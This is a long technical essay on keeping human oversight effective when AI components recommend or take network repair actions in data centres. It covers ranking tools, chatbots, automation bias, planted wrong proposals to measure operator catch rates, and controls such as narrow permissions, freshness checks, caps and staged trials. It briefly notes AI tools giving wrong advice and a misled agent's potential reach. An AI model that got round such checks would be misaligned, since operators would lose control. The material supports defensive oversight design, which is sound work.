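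In the same tests, when SWARM ranked actions by how long the slowest 1% of short transfers took, those transfers took at most 0.1% longer with its choice than with the best available action. With the closest competing method, they took up to 79.3% longer.

The choice of measure can change the ranking. SWARM sometimes kept faulty links in use when its ranking prioritized the slowest short transfers, but sometimes disabled both links and rebalanced the traffic when it prioritized average speed. The operator needs to know which measure the list uses, especially if one customer depends on short transfers and another on long ones. If actions are within 10% of each other on one measure, SWARM treats them as tied and compares them on the next. A display could show these ties so that the operator doesn't assume the first action is much better than the second.

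Calculating a recommendation can use up the time operators have to review it. SWARM takes up to five minutes for a network with 16,000 servers, and the cloud provider wants a repair in place within five minutes of locating the fault. The provider could start the calculation while operators are still checking the diagnosis, or use a rougher estimate when time is short.

These results come from a prototype in emulated networks and a testbed with six racks. A later version, *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking*, also reports large improvements on incidents from a big cloud provider. Both are evidence that the ranking can find better repairs, but neither establishes that operators make better decisions when they see the ranking.

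### Asking questions in a conversation

An operator looking at rack 7's request may want to know something that isn't on the screen, such as whether anyone replaced the module last month, and a conversational interface lets them ask. ByteDance has used NetAssistant, the chatbot mentioned above, since April 2020. In July and August 2023 it had 476 users, and on most days people used it 100 to 200 times. Many of the users were engineers from other teams who wanted to know whether the network was causing a problem with their service.

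Wang and colleagues at ByteDance studied 7,189 earlier requests to the network team and found that many were vague. A user might ask about "Santa Clara" when two sections of the network are there, or ask only whether there was an incident. Their system, NetAssistant, therefore identifies which part of the network the user means and what kind of check they want. It asks for any missing details and, if several checks fit, lets the user choose one. It then runs a fixed procedure that network engineers have written.

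A language model helps interpret the question but doesn't diagnose the fault. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that language models had difficulty with diagnostic logic and live monitoring data, though newer models may do better.

The NetAssistant chatbot reduced daily requests to on-call engineers by roughly 50–90%. When users still needed an engineer, the chatbot's results usually shortened the work by 20–25%. The first figure is less certain because it is based on users who asked the chatbot and then didn't contact an engineer, some of whom may have given up or found help elsewhere.

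From March to August 2023, between 8% and 12% of the network problems that NetAssistant reported were false alarms. It missed at most 1.25% of network incidents in any month, and none in four of the six months. But this count covers only incidents that users noticed and engineers later reviewed. Wang and colleagues consider missed incidents much more harmful, because a user who hears that the network is healthy will look for the fault in the wrong place.

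A conversation is a poor way to approve an action. The operator may not know to ask about port 8, and important details can get lost among earlier answers. Answers can also be slow. Most of NetAssistant's common checks take 5 to 10 seconds, which its users found acceptable but close to the limit. The request for rack 7 should therefore stay in a fixed layout, with the conversation beside it for follow-up questions.

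### Checking the operator's own plan

The operator can also propose an action first and have the system check it for problems. If the operator plans to drain router B, the system might warn that this would leave rack 12 short of capacity. This way, the operator forms a judgement without the software's influence but doesn't have to do the tedious capacity calculation by hand. SWARM could support this check because it evaluates whichever actions it receives.

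The operator has to have a plan first, which takes time and experience. The operator can also be misled when the system raises no objection. If the system checks only capacity, it will accept a drain of rack 7's link even when the board in router B is failing. So it should list what it did and did not check, for example "capacity checked; cause of fault not checked".

The four forms suit different situations:

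| Form | Main advantage | Main disadvantage | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Quick to read | Directs attention to one answer | Draining a link when the evidence agrees |
| Ranked list | Provides alternatives if the first answer is wrong | Takes longer to compare; may omit the right answer | Choosing between the link and router B |
| Conversation | Can answer unexpected questions | The operator has to know what to ask | Investigating a confusing fault |
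| Critique of the operator's plan | Preserves an independent judgement | Slower; needs an experienced operator | Planned work, such as new router software |

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An explanation should help an operator notice when a recommendation is wrong. But it is also an argument for accepting the recommendation, and a language model can produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

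Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had online participants judge the tone of reviews or answer logic questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. In some tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explaining the AI's answers didn't increase the benefit. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

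Explanations that make operators accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, can still be useful if operators reject too many good ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and that explanations raise the acceptance rate from 85% to 95% for right recommendations and from 40% to 60% for wrong ones. Operators then accept nine more right recommendations and two more wrong ones.

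In the earlier cost example, rejecting a correct recommendation costs 6,000 euros, so the nine extra acceptances save 54,000 euros. Two wrong link drains cost 20,000 euros, so the explanations are worthwhile for links. Two wrong router drains cost 200,000 euros, so for routers the explanations cost more than they save.

To detect this problem, a company should include known wrong recommendations in replayed incidents and record separately how often operators accept right and wrong ones. It can't detect the problem by asking operators whether they like the explanations. Alibaba's operators rated BiAn's explanations as not helpful, somewhat helpful or very helpful, and rarely chose the lowest rating. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba note that an explanation could provide useful context even when the first-ranked device was wrong, but that doesn't show that the explanation helped anyone reject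 the wrong device.

Network operators know more about their task than Bansal and colleagues' participants did about theirs, and they can often test a claim. An explanation that points to an independent measurement may work better for them than one that only describes the AI's reasoning. For rack 7, the operator can check "the light is weak" in seconds, but "the pattern is consistent with an optical fault" gives them nothing to check.

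### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Another approach is to make people think about the problem before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 participants, who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants made their own choice before they saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their choice. Others had to wait for the recommendation, and others saw it only if they asked.

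These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations, compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation at once. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a network company that chooses the design its operators like best could end up with one that helps them catch fewer mistakes. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't.

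For rack 7, the system could first show the loss counters, the light readings and the errors on port 8, then have the operator choose between the link, the board and "unclear". It would show its recommendation only after the operator answered. If the two answers differed, the operator and the system would both check the evidence again. Agreement would be weak confirmation if both answers relied on the same faulty sensor.

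The cost calculation can help to decide where this is worthwhile. Suppose the extra step takes two minutes, which costs 400 euros in the running example. At *p* = 0.95, the average saving from a higher catch rate is

*0.05 × increase in catch rate × W*

For router B, where *W* is 100,000 euros, the step saves more than it costs if it raises the catch rate by more than 8 percentage points. For a link, where *W* is 10,000 euros, the increase would have to exceed 80 points, which is impossible if operators already catch 80% of mistakes. Deciding first therefore suits router drains better than link drains. In a large incident, when several requests are waiting, two minutes may be too long even for a router drain.

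### Showing confidence without misleading the operator

BiAn scores the suspect devices relative to one another, and the scores always add up to 1, so a device can score highly even if the real fault is elsewhere. An operator who sees "95%" will naturally mistake it for the chance that the recommendation is right.

The way a system asks for an answer can also change the score. When Wang and colleagues required explanations from BiAn's language model, its scores became more decisive. They give the example of scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 changing to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The system would look more confident to an operator, but its accuracy stayed the same.

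Averaging repeated answers doesn't always solve the problem. BiAn runs its final scoring step three times, and the scores can differ from run to run. Suppose two devices receive these scores:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Device 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 1.67 |

Device 2 has the higher average score because of one unusual run, but Device 1 came first in the other two. BiAn uses the average rank and puts Device 1 first. "First in two of three runs" would be more informative to the operator than either average, because it shows that the runs disagreed. It still isn't a probability, since all three runs could share the same mistake.

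Past results are usually better to display than the model's own score. "88 of 100 similar drains were right" shows the operator what happened and how many cases support the figure. However, those cases must resemble the current one in the ways that affect the outcome. For rack 7, the five cases with errors on a neighbouring port are more relevant than the other 95, but five is too few for a reliable percentage, so the screen should show the count without a percentage.

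A system can also use words instead of numbers. NetAssistant reports "unhealthy" only for severe and widespread network problems and uses "warning" for smaller ones, partly because false alarms are hard to avoid. Such labels are easy to read, but they combine how serious a problem is with how certain the system is. An operator deciding whether to drain router B needs to know each separately, because a board failure could be very serious even if the evidence for it is weak.

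### Experts, novices and long explanations

An operator may not have time to read a long explanation during a fault. A 600-word explanation takes about three minutes to read, and in the running example that delay costs 600 euros. An experienced operator may need only the proposed action, the errors on port 8 and the effect on traffic.

Alibaba's operators asked for changes that address this: a bold title at the top of each notification, detailed explanations that they could open or close, and the original alerts in the same message. BiAn now includes these, along with links to traffic and packet-loss data. For rack 7, the full alert history could stay closed, but the evidence against the drain should always be visible, because an operator in a hurry is unlikely to open a section to see it.

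A novice may not be able to judge whether the explanation for a recommendation is true. "The light is weak, so the module is faulty" sounds reasonable to someone who doesn't know that a damaged fibre or a dirty connector can also weaken the light. A longer explanation won't help if the novice can't judge that either.

A test with a clear expected result would be more useful. For example, the screen could include an option to send test traffic through port 8 and explain that losses there would suggest a faulty board, while a clean result would make a faulty module or fibre more likely. Experienced engineers should write these tests in advance, as ByteDance's engineers do with NetAssistant's procedures. If the same model produces both the diagnosis and the test, both may contain the same mistake.

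Operators can learn to use the screen without learning to find errors in it. Most of Alibaba's operators became proficient with BiAn after a few real incidents, and ByteDance's users learned to ask more precise questions, but a novice who can use every part of the screen may still approve the wrong drain. For router B, a novice's approval should therefore need a second opinion from an experienced operator until the company has measured how often the novice catches errors.

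## Making sure operators check what they approve

Requiring approval prevents harm only if operators check recommendations before accepting them. The log shows the same approval whether an operator studied the evidence for draining a router or approved out of habit, so the network company has to measure how often its operators catch wrong recommendations and find out what helps them catch more.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing unreported faults

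Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough, or to miss a problem because the system did not report it. Human-factors researchers call the first a commission error and the second an omission error. Suppose a board in router B is failing. An operator makes a commission error by approving a recommendation to drain rack 7's link even though the screen lists errors on port 8. The operator makes an omission error if another port then starts losing packets without setting off an alarm and they overlook the rising count on the dashboard.

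Approval requests can prevent only commission errors. If the system doesn't notice a fault, it has nothing to ask about.

A commission error can happen in three ways. The operator may never look at port 8's readings, may look at them but trust the system over them, or may look without taking them in. A log of which readings the operator opened would reveal only the first.

Complacency is a related decline in monitoring while automation seems to be working well. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Network operators often work this way, handling a phone call and two open tickets alongside an approval request. Complacency is harder to notice when the recommendations are usually right. If one recommendation in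 200 is wrong and an operator reviews ten per shift, they will see a wrong one about once every 20 shifts.

### The flight-simulator experiments

In the classic experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for an experiment of the same design.

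In one experiment, eighty students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six.

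| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' overall results but made them far more likely to miss events it didn't announce. They caught about 35% of its wrong recommendations and followed the rest, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

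These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, estimating on average that 82% of its recommendations were right when 94% were. A network company therefore can't find out whether operators check recommendations by asking how much they trust the component.

The students had only ten seconds to respond to a gauge while steering. A trained operator with several minutes to consider a router drain might do much better, so the 35% is a warning about what can happen but a poor estimate for any particular operations centre.

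### Do operators cope worse with failures when more is automated?

Some researchers predict a trade-off they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves results while it works, but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of which used students. In these experiments, more automation correlated with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and with worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34).

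The second correlation was much stronger, −0.90, in experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action. For rack 7, a system that automates analysis would report weak light, while one that also automates the choice would recommend a drain. The comparison covered at most six experiments, so the exact figure is unreliable. The result still suggests a reason to let operators choose the action in some cases, even when the system could choose for them.

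Experiments in more realistic settings have produced different results. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room and did not find the trade-off. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also studied a complex control environment, where participants reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions, and their performance varied least at the highest level of automation.

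In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the control-room study did not test the prediction properly. Three of them also worked on the 2014 meta-analysis. In a later response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex system.

The disagreement matters to a network company because its operators are more like the control-room experts than the students, but its approval requests resemble the students' task. The company can't infer its own catch rate from either side's results, but it can measure that rate directly, with far less effort than settling the dispute would take.

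### Are people with AI more accurate than AI alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (*g* = 0.64), but they did not do better than the people or the AI alone, whichever was stronger.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) extends this work to 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents found the papers and extracted the results with little human involvement, so individual entries may contain errors that a human reviewer would have caught. The overall results still agree with those of the earlier analysis.

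A company therefore can't assume that adding an operator makes a good component more accurate. But the main reason to require approval for draining router B is to stop a rare and expensive mistake, and an average over many tasks doesn't show how often a reviewer would do that.

*EduPanel* (2026) comes closer to that question by testing whether experts could recognise planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors of two points on the rating scale and 55% of errors of four points.

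The experts rarely acted on the mistakes they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and in 17% of cases where the AI was right. Some may already have had a correct rating, but the result suggests that a company should use operators' actions to measure whether they catch mistakes. An operator who types "port 8 looks odd" and then approves the drain would count as having missed the mistake.

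None of these experiments followed operators over months of real work. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and found no study whose main contribution was a long-term human-factors evaluation of a language-model agent in live operations. In large studies of cloud incidents, staff judged whether the agent's answers seemed correct or readable, but such studies don't measure automation bias, fatigue from repeated reviews, or how well operators hand over a problem to the next shift.

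### Amazon's outdated wiki

In March 2026, an incident at Amazon drew attention to what can happen when an engineer acts on wrong advice. Amazon says the engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company published this account to dispute a report in the Financial Times. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, an article for Fortune, describes that report and another by CNBC:

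| | The Financial Times and CNBC, according to Fortune | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Outages | Four serious incidents on the retail website in one week, one lasting six hours | A few separate, unrelated outages that varied in length and effect |
| Role of AI | An internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents; someone deleted the line before the meeting about them | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI |
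| Response | A senior executive planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop | Updated guidance, but no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |

Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims, and that the outages did not involve its cloud business, AWS.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. "Controlled friction" could mean automatic tests or slower releases instead of approvals, and Amazon may have removed the line about AI because it was wrong. But Amazon's statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with its own description of an engineer following wrong advice. The company seems to treat the cause as a user error whose damage its systems failed to limit.

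The public record doesn't show which outage this was, what the advice said, or what the engineer changed. Nor does it show whether the tool displayed the wiki page's age, whether the engineer checked the advice, or whether a colleague reviewed the change. The type of tool is also uncertain, because Roytburg quotes Amazon as calling it "an agent", while Amazon calls it "an AI tool" on its own page. Without these details, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether this was automation bias. The engineer may have carefully checked the advice against other documents that were equally out of date.

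If the engineer made the change by hand, the AI only gave advice. The same thing could happen at the example data centre. Suppose a wiki page lists rack 7 as connected to port 7 of router B, but technicians moved the cable to port 9 last month. An agent reads the page and advises an operator to shut port 7, which now serves rack 12. An operator who types the command may feel more responsible for it than one who presses Approve, but has no better information. A live query of what is connected to port 7 would reveal the mistake in seconds.

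### What approval logs can reveal

The easiest place to look for unchecked approvals is the log. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest examining how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. The paper is a working draft for banks and similar firms and reports no results, but its approach would also suit a network.

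Under the draft's scheme, a deployment counts as requiring approval for every important action only if there is evidence in the log that reviewers really consider the proposals. If they approve by reflex, the deployment moves to a category in which the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain, regardless of the software's settings. A network company using this scheme would assess the risk of a "semi-automated" drain as if it were automatic when operators approve it without checking.

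Each measure can also mislead:

| Measure | Possible sign of unchecked approval | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | Most router drains approved within ten seconds | The operator had already investigated the fault |
| Rejections and edits | Far fewer than the number of wrong recommendations | None, if the company's estimate of wrong recommendations is sound |
| Difference between cases | Conflicting evidence takes no longer to review than clear evidence | The operator tested the doubtful part earlier |
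| Readings opened | The operator never opens the detailed counters | The main screen already shows the important ones |

The second row can put an upper limit on the catch rate. Suppose operators received 1,000 recommendations, and an independent check of a random sample indicates that 5%, or about 50, were wrong. If operators rejected or edited only 10, they caught at most about 20% of the wrong ones, and fewer if some of their objections were unjustified.

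A large number of objections is only weak evidence that operators are checking recommendations carefully, because operators who rejected 50 recommendations might have rejected 50 good ones. Bilal and colleagues recommend logging acceptances, edits, rejections, overrides and emergency bypasses separately, which at least lets the company look up what happened after each.

A minimum approval time would not ensure that operators check recommendations, because they can wait 30 seconds without reading anything. It would also make approval times useless for identifying operators who approve without checking.

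### Planting wrong proposals

To measure the catch rate directly, the company can give operators recommendations that it knows are wrong. Hsu and colleagues propose doing this periodically in live work and intercepting the action if a reviewer approves it. For a network, the procedure could be:

1. An engineer copies a genuine request and introduces one mistake, such as the wrong port or a missing warning about rack 12.

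2. The system places the request in the normal queue. Its appearance gives the operator no clue that it is a test.

3. The controller has a list of the test requests and refuses to execute them.

4. As soon as the operator decides, the system reveals the test and explains the mistake.

5. The log records the decision, the time it took, the kind of mistake and how busy the operator was.

The block can fail, so the planted action should be harmless even if it gets through. Hsu and colleagues specify "benign" wrong actions for this purpose. At the example data centre, the safest tests would name equipment that carries no customer traffic. If operators could recognise the tests by this, the company would do better to replay an incident in a training session.

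The company also shouldn't plant requests during a large incident, because a test could delay a real repair. The tests therefore miss the hours when the catch rate may be lowest. Replaying incidents with several requests arriving at once can fill part of this gap, though operators who know they are in an exercise may be more alert than usual.

Tests in live work can also make operators more alert. If operators receive 800 requests in six months and 40 are wrong, adding 40 wrong requests as tests raises the share of wrong requests from 5% to 9.5%. Operators who find mistakes more often may look for them more carefully. The measured rate then applies only while the tests continue, which is a good reason to keep running them.

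Planted proposals measure commission errors. To measure omission errors, engineers can create a harmless fault on a spare link, suppress its alarm, and record whether anyone notices the fault from the counters.

Operators need to know in advance that tests will happen, but not when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, operators can protect themselves by rejecting anything slightly unusual. It is safer to use the results to compare screens, shifts and kinds of mistake.

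### Estimating a catch rate from 40 planted cases

Suppose operators reject or correct 32 of the 40 planted requests. The estimated catch rate is 32/40, or 80%, but 40 cases are few enough for chance to matter. Bilal and colleagues advise reporting such rates with a binomial interval, which allows for the variation to expect when each case has two possible results. One common version is the Wilson interval. With *n* cases, an observed rate *r* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

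*(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

For 32 caught out of 40, this gives a range of 65% to 90%. The range would be 49% to 94% for 8 out of 10, and 74% to 85% for 160 out of 200.

The company doesn't always need a narrow range for the catch rate. With the costs used earlier, requiring approval to drain router B is cheaper than acting automatically if the catch rate is above 40%, so 40 planted cases are enough to support keeping the approval.

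However, the interval covers only chance. It doesn't allow for planted mistakes being easier to spot than real ones. Suppose half of the planted requests contained an obvious mistake and half a subtle one:

| Planted mistake | Cases | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as a link that belongs to another rack | 20 | 19 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Subtle, such as a wrong conclusion from errors on port 8 | 20 | 13 | 65% | 43–82% |
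| All | 40 | 32 | 80% | 65–90% |

If 80% of the component's real mistakes are subtle, the expected catch rate is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71%. The company can estimate the share of subtle mistakes from the wrong recommendations it found in earlier tests.

Even this correction may not be enough. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares planted and real errors in a system that turns questions into database queries, using automatic checks instead of human reviewers. Simple rule-based checks stopped every planted error of the kind they covered, and checks by a language model stopped 70–90%. But the combined system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model actually produced.

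If the same were true of network operators and they were half as likely to catch real mistakes as planted ones, a measured rate of 80% would mean a real rate of 40%, the point at which approval for router B stops being worthwhile. The company should therefore base its planted cases on mistakes the component has made, and later check how many real mistakes operators let through.

Breaking the results down further soon leaves too few cases in each group to compare. If operators catch 18 of 20 planted mistakes by day and 14 of 20 at night, the intervals are 70–97% and 48–85%. These overlap widely, so the company would need more cases before concluding that the night shift checks less carefully.

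### Giving operators fewer requests and more time

Operators are more prone to complacency when other tasks compete for their attention, so an operator reviewing a router drain should have as few other duties as possible. If a proper check takes two minutes, 40 requests an hour would require 80 minutes of checking, which is impossible however well trained the operator is. The company could limit each operator to, say, 10 requests an hour and send the rest to a colleague.

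The company can also send fewer requests. Bilal and colleagues warn that repeated requests with little information encourage operators to approve them routinely. If the component sends a separate request for each of six links affected by one faulty board, the operator must make six decisions and may miss their common cause. A single request showing all six links is quicker to review and makes the faulty board easier to identify.

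*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of how staff in security operations centres view language models, reviews earlier research on their working conditions. These teams watch for attacks on computer systems, which is similar to network operations work. The research describes alert fatigue and overload, and links burnout to workload, false alarms and too little support from management. In one of the earlier studies, however, participants didn't regard false alarms as a main problem, and complained more about managers who focused on metrics while analysts needed usable tools. A network company could make the same mistake by rewarding operators for approving requests quickly.

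### A second reviewer

If each of two operators independently catches 80% of mistakes, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so together they catch 96%. But they usually see the same screen. Suppose that in 10 of 100 wrong recommendations, the screen leaves out the fact that would reveal the mistake. Each operator independently catches 80 of the other 90. Together they miss those 10 and about one more, so they catch about 89%.

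People may also each do less when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. In her own second experiment, 48 students flew the simulator alone and 96 worked in pairs. The pairs made as many automation errors as the people working alone.

The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the first could press the buttons, so the setup was closer to a busy colleague glancing at the screen than to a separate review. Before anyone drains router B, the second operator should review the evidence without seeing the first operator's decision, preferably using a different source, such as the ticket history or a direct query to the router. This takes more of both operators' time, so it makes sense only for actions with a large blast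 radius.

### Training and rotation

Skitka used the same experiment to test three kinds of instruction. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's recommendations, and others that they had to. A third group also learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation.

| Instruction | Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | Catch rate |
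|---|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 | 36% |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 | 45% |
| Explanation of the two errors | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. The on-screen prompt didn't help, and none of the measures reduced omission errors. Adding "Please check before approving" to a network company's requests will probably do little. Showing operators examples of the component's past mistakes, such as the time it diagnosed a link fault when a board was failing, is more promising. The students' training and tests took place in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Regular planted cases could serve as reminders.

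Changing the operator's work may reduce complacency more effectively. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, a computer modelling study, reports that earlier experiments had established that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. The company could send one link fault in 20 to an operator without a recommendation, or rotate operators between approving requests and diagnosing faults by hand. This would also help preserve their skills. Manual work is slower, so the faults chosen for it should be ones that can wait.

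Rotation has a drawback when a fault continues across shifts. An operator who takes over mid-investigation may accept the component's diagnosis because only the previous operator knew the evidence against it. The handover note should state what remains uncertain, for example "port 8 not tested yet".

### Operators who ignore good advice

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which means relying on it too much, from disuse, which means neglecting it when it would help. For example, an operator who has seen three false alarms about router B may dismiss the next alarm, even if the board is now failing.

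Measures against automation bias can increase disuse. Suppose operator A rejects 90% of wrong router drains and 30% of right ones, while operator B rejects 75% of wrong drains and 3% of right ones. A catches more of the wrong drains, but if 95 of 100 requests are right, A also rejects about 28 good recommendations and B only about 3. With the earlier costs of 100,000 euros for a wrong drain and 6,000 for rejecting a right one, A's errors cost 221,000 euros and B's about 142,000.

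To detect disuse, the company has to find out what happened after each rejection. If an operator rejected a drain and a technician later found the faulty board, the recommendation was probably right.

If operators distrust the component because it is often wrong about routers, they have a good reason, and the company should improve its router recommendations or stop showing them. If those recommendations have since improved, operators need to see recent results for them, including cases in which operators rejected good advice. A general campaign to increase trust would be risky because it could also lead operators to accept more wrong recommendations.

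Blame can cause disuse too. If managers investigate every harmful drain that an operator approved but never look at the outages that a rejected drain would have shortened, rejecting is safer for the operator. Reviewing both kinds of error in the same meeting would reduce the incentive to reject.

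## Limiting and reversing automatic actions

When a system drains a link without an operator's approval, other safeguards have to stop a wrong action, limit its harm or undo it.

Suppose the loss counters and light readings for rack 7's link to router B agree, and router B's other ports are clean. The decision-support component proposes a drain, an action the company has fully automated. It sends the proposal to a controller, the conventional software that changes the network's settings, and the safeguards apply from that point on.

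### Permission limited to the task

To drain a link, the controller has to change its routing cost, open or shut its two ports and send test traffic. The company can give the controller an account that allows only these commands, and only on the 128 links between racks and routers. Bilal and colleagues recommend narrow interfaces like this over general command-line access, which would also let a misled agent restart router B.

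Limiting the account's permissions prevents the wrong kind of action, but the account can still drain the wrong link because it has access to all 128 links. Permissions also tend to grow. An engineer who grants wider access during an emergency may forget to withdraw it, so temporary rights should expire automatically.

### Fresh and complete data

Before the drain, the controller should reread the counters and the state of rack 7's other links, and cancel the drain if any reading is more than, say, a minute old. This catches proposals that were right ten minutes ago but no longer are.

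Recent data can still be incomplete. *CrossCheck* (2026), a paper on systems that control wide-area networks, describes an outage in which the controller worked correctly. Regional programs collected readings from routers and combined them into a simplified map of the network. After a faulty update, some programs didn't wait for every router to respond, so the map left out capacity that existed. The controller found the best paths on that map but couldn't fit all the traffic onto them, which led to throttling and congestion. The controller's checks would have rejected a map that was empty or had an empty region, but this map was missing only some of the capacity.

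For a drain, the more dangerous mapping error is showing a broken link as working. If rack 12's failed link to router D still appears healthy, the controller may drain another of the rack's links and leave it without enough capacity. Comparing separate measurements can reveal the error, because a link reported as healthy but carrying no traffic is suspicious. Checking that data is recent and complete will not catch a faulty sensor that reports the wrong light level every second.

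### Testing against rules and a simulated copy

Next, the controller tests the network as it would be after the drain. Bilal and colleagues list four properties that such a test can cover:

| Property | What it requires | In the example data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Traffic arrives where it should | Every rack can still reach every other rack |
| Isolation | Traffic never arrives where it shouldn't | One customer's servers can't reach another's |
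| Waypoint | Traffic passes through a required device | Traffic from outside still goes through the firewall |
| Freedom from loops | No packet returns to a device it has already passed | Packets don't circulate between router B and a rack |

These properties don't include load, so the company also needs a simulated copy of the network to check that the remaining links can carry current and expected traffic.

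A drain can end safely but pass through an unsafe state on the way. After the routing cost of rack 7's link rises, router B has to send packets for rack 7 by a detour, perhaps through rack 12's switch and router A. If rack 12's switch hasn't yet received the new cost, it may send the packets straight back to router B, and they will circulate until it does. Bilal and colleagues therefore require the rules to hold at every moment of a change:

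*I(xₜ) = 1 for every t from 0 to T*

Here *xₜ* is the state of the network at time *t*, *T* is the end of the change, and *I* equals 1 if the network meets all the rules.

Even a perfect checker covers only the properties and equipment in its model. If the model treats two fibres as independent but both run through the same duct, the test will overestimate how well rack 7 can survive another failure. Bilal and colleagues also warn of defects in the checker and of equipment that doesn't carry out a command correctly.

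They propose a risk score that includes how well the tests cover a change:

*risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)*

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the controller may act if the risk is at most 0.3. An untested change that affects one rack in 32 and closely resembles past changes (novelty 0.1) scores 0.016 + 0.025 + 0.25, or about 0.29, so it would pass this part of the check despite having no test coverage. The company should therefore set a minimum for coverage as well as a limit on the total risk.

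### A cap on links out of service

The company might allow at most one link per rack, and four in the whole data centre, to be out of service at once. If faulty readings lead the component to propose dozens of drains that each pass the earlier checks, the cap limits automatic drains to four, and the rest go to an operator.

The count has to include links that are out for other reasons, such as a fibre cut or a technician's work. The controller also has to reserve a place under the cap before it starts a drain. Otherwise, if it checks two drains at the same time, it could count three links out for each and start both, leaving five out.

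A cap also protects against human error. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes an authorised employee who followed an established playbook to remove a few servers, but entered one input wrongly and removed many more. Since both the employee and the procedure were approved, only a limit on how many servers could be removed would have caught the mistake.

A cap applies to correct and incorrect drains alike, so four incorrect drains could still go ahead. It can also block good repairs. If a board serving eight of router B's links fails, the cap will stop half of the drains. That is a reasonable time to involve an operator, because draining the whole router may be the better repair.

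### A trial on a small part

The controller can first move a tenth of the link's traffic, wait two minutes and then move the rest. This can reveal problems that the simulation missed, such as another link that runs more slowly than recorded. The company can test a new version of the drain software in a similar way, on one rack, then four, then all 32.

A short trial can easily miss a rare problem. If a change makes one request in 1,000 fail and the trial covers 2,000 requests, there is about a 14% chance (0.999²⁰⁰⁰) that none of them fails. A trial at 03:10 also can't show what will happen under the morning's traffic.

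### A watch on service measures

After the drain, the controller should monitor what customers experience, such as failed requests and slow transfers. The drained link's own counters don't help because the link carries no traffic.

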